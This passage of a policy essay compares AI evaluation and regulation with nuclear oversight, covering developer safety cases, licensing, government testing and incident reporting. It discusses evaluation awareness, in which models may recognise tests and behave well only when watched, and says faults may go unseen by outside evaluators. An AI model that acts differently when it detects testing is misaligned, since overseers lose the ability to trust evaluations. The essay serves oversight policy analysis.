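Samples are also less useful when the product changes quickly. NRC inspectors can return to the same pump for 40 years, and what they learn at one plant often applies to others of the same design. An AI company may replace a model within months, train it further after release or connect it to new tools, and each change can make earlier results obsolete. Fast replacement helps a little, because a flawed model may go out of use before its flaw does much harm, whereas a flawed reactor vessel stays in place for decades. But developers often build new models from older models or their outputs, so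 some flaws may carry over.

The largest difference is probably in the science. Nuclear regulators argue about whether 2,200°F is the right limit, but they have a limit, a physical theory of why cladding fails, and decades of experiments to test the codes. AI evaluators have no accepted equivalent for most dangers. If a test shows that a model can do 60 percent of the steps in an attack, evaluators have no theory for converting that result into a probability of harm. The British committee listed the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first among ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards.

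This lack of theory hurts both developers and evaluators, so it narrows the asymmetry between them. It also makes an optimistic judgment harder to challenge. Everyone can see that a vendor has failed if its code gives 2,300°F, but when an AI developer calls a risk "low", there is usually no agreed measurement that could contradict it.

### Who should produce the evidence

Disagreements about AI regulation are partly about which of these premises matters most. People who worry mainly about the developer's superior knowledge will want the developer to make the case for safety, while those who worry about its motives will want the government to run the tests.

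#### Safety cases written by developers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required them for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. In a 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI, proposing that a developer could argue, among other things, that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it if it tried, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm.

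The approach makes good use of the developer's knowledge and puts the burden of proof on the company. The British committee adopts part of it, calling for mandatory safety assessments, with independent scrutiny, before high-risk systems go into use. Evaluation awareness seriously weakens any argument that a model can be trusted to behave well, because the evidence comes largely from tests the model may recognise. Arguments that a model is unable to cause harm, or that it can be controlled, are stronger, but inability arguments will cover fewer and fewer models as abilities improve.

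A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards in the aircraft's safety case open and another 30 percent unclassified. The people involved had largely assumed that the aircraft was already safe. A competent, sceptical reader might have stopped it from flying with those hazards open, so governments still need their own expertise when they rely on safety cases.

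#### Approval before release

In 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing as one way to regulate frontier AI, and Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that he favoured an agency with the power to license the most capable models. The British committee's report of November 2026 takes a similar position. It calls for a new regulator, separate from the UK AI Security Institute, that could demand independent verification of safety claims, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the institute would supply technical evidence.

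The main advantage of requiring approval for releases is that an unanswered question would delay the product, just as it delays a nuclear licence, so the company would have a reason to find the answer. But approval of releases alone would not have covered the Medicare model. The committee recognises this problem and also wants the regulator to be able to pause high-risk training and testing.

The pace of AI development is a harder objection. The NRC aims to review a request for a large power increase in 12 months, and an AI model may be obsolete by then. A faster review would have to rely more on the developer's analysis, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, while a slower one could leave customers with older models that have weaker safeguards. The regulator might limit this trade-off by approving a company's methods in advance and then reviewing only what is different about each model. But an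 error in an approved method could then affect every model, just as an error in a vendor's topical report can affect every plant that relies on it.

#### Tests run by government

Governments that distrust developers' evidence can collect their own. Australia's planned AI regulator would conduct independent evaluations as well as enforce penalties. In October the parliamentary committee also advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, and to let companies train models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In its final report, the committee calls for "employee-like access". For companies that train abroad, it suggests relying on the international network of AI safety institutes.

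That suggestion is sensible, since Australia can't send inspectors into a Californian office on its own authority. But Australia would then depend on other governments as well as on the companies, and Washington can interrupt this kind of access, as Britain found in September. Domestic capacity is also a problem. Australia's AI Safety Institute only opened in early 2026, and Services Australia had known about the Medicare breach for eight days before anyone told the institute.

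Government testing addresses the objection that developers evaluate their own systems. It reveals less about what happens inside the company, unless the testers can also examine records and question staff. It could also make developers feel less responsible for safety if they began to treat a government test as proof of it. Nuclear law avoids this by keeping the licensee responsible whatever the inspectors find.

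#### Voluntary cooperation

The White House Accord rests on voluntary promises, as does most government testing in Britain and the United States. The case for this approach is partly practical. Evaluation methods change every few months, and a law could require methods that researchers soon abandon. Cooperative companies have shown evaluators internal material that a narrow legal right of access might not have covered. A small country that demands too much could also lose access to the best models.

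The Medicare case weakens this position but does not refute it. OpenAI used its discretion badly in August and better in October. The companies' own statements are stronger evidence, since Kwon said a mandatory framework would set "clear expectations". But he and Anthropic's representatives were endorsing mandatory incident reports, which place little burden on a developer, and not a regulator's power to stop training.

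The positions are therefore closest on compulsory incident reporting. Such reporting also addresses the part of the asymmetry that most resembles the nuclear one, because a company knows about its incidents, or could discover them, while outsiders often cannot find out.

### Verdict on the four premises

**The developer knows more.** This is true of events and records. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for 29 days before Australia did, which is as clear an example as any in the nuclear cases. The claim is only partly true of the model itself. Developers have better tools and more experience with their models, but they often can't predict what a model will do, and outsiders have sometimes discovered important behaviour first.

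The premise that the evaluator cannot find things out independently is false as a general claim, and the nuclear analogy is weakest here. Evaluators can establish that a model has a dangerous ability by watching the model use it. It is much harder for them to establish that an ability is absent, or that a model will behave well when it does not detect that it is being tested. For training and internal use, the premise is about as true as it is for a nuclear plant, and perhaps more so, because the NRC has resident inspectors and a legal right to see the records.

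**The developer gains from a favourable account of safety.** This is at least as true of AI as of reactors. Competition in AI is faster, and the legal duties of accuracy and disclosure are newer, narrower and different from country to country. Developers' interest in finding security flaws before attackers do works against this incentive, but it doesn't extend to findings that would stop a release.

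**Outside checks examine only a small sample.** Evaluators can sample a finished model's answers far more heavily than any inspector can sample a plant. But they see very little of the training runs, internal use and company controls, and their samples go out of date sooner than an inspector's.

Evaluators may thus find a model's dangerous abilities if they have enough time and can test it with the safeguards off. It is reasonable to expect serious faults to go unseen if they appear only in training, in internal use or when the model does not think it is being tested. Outsiders will probably learn of most of those only if the developer looks for them and reports what it finds, or if a victim notices first.
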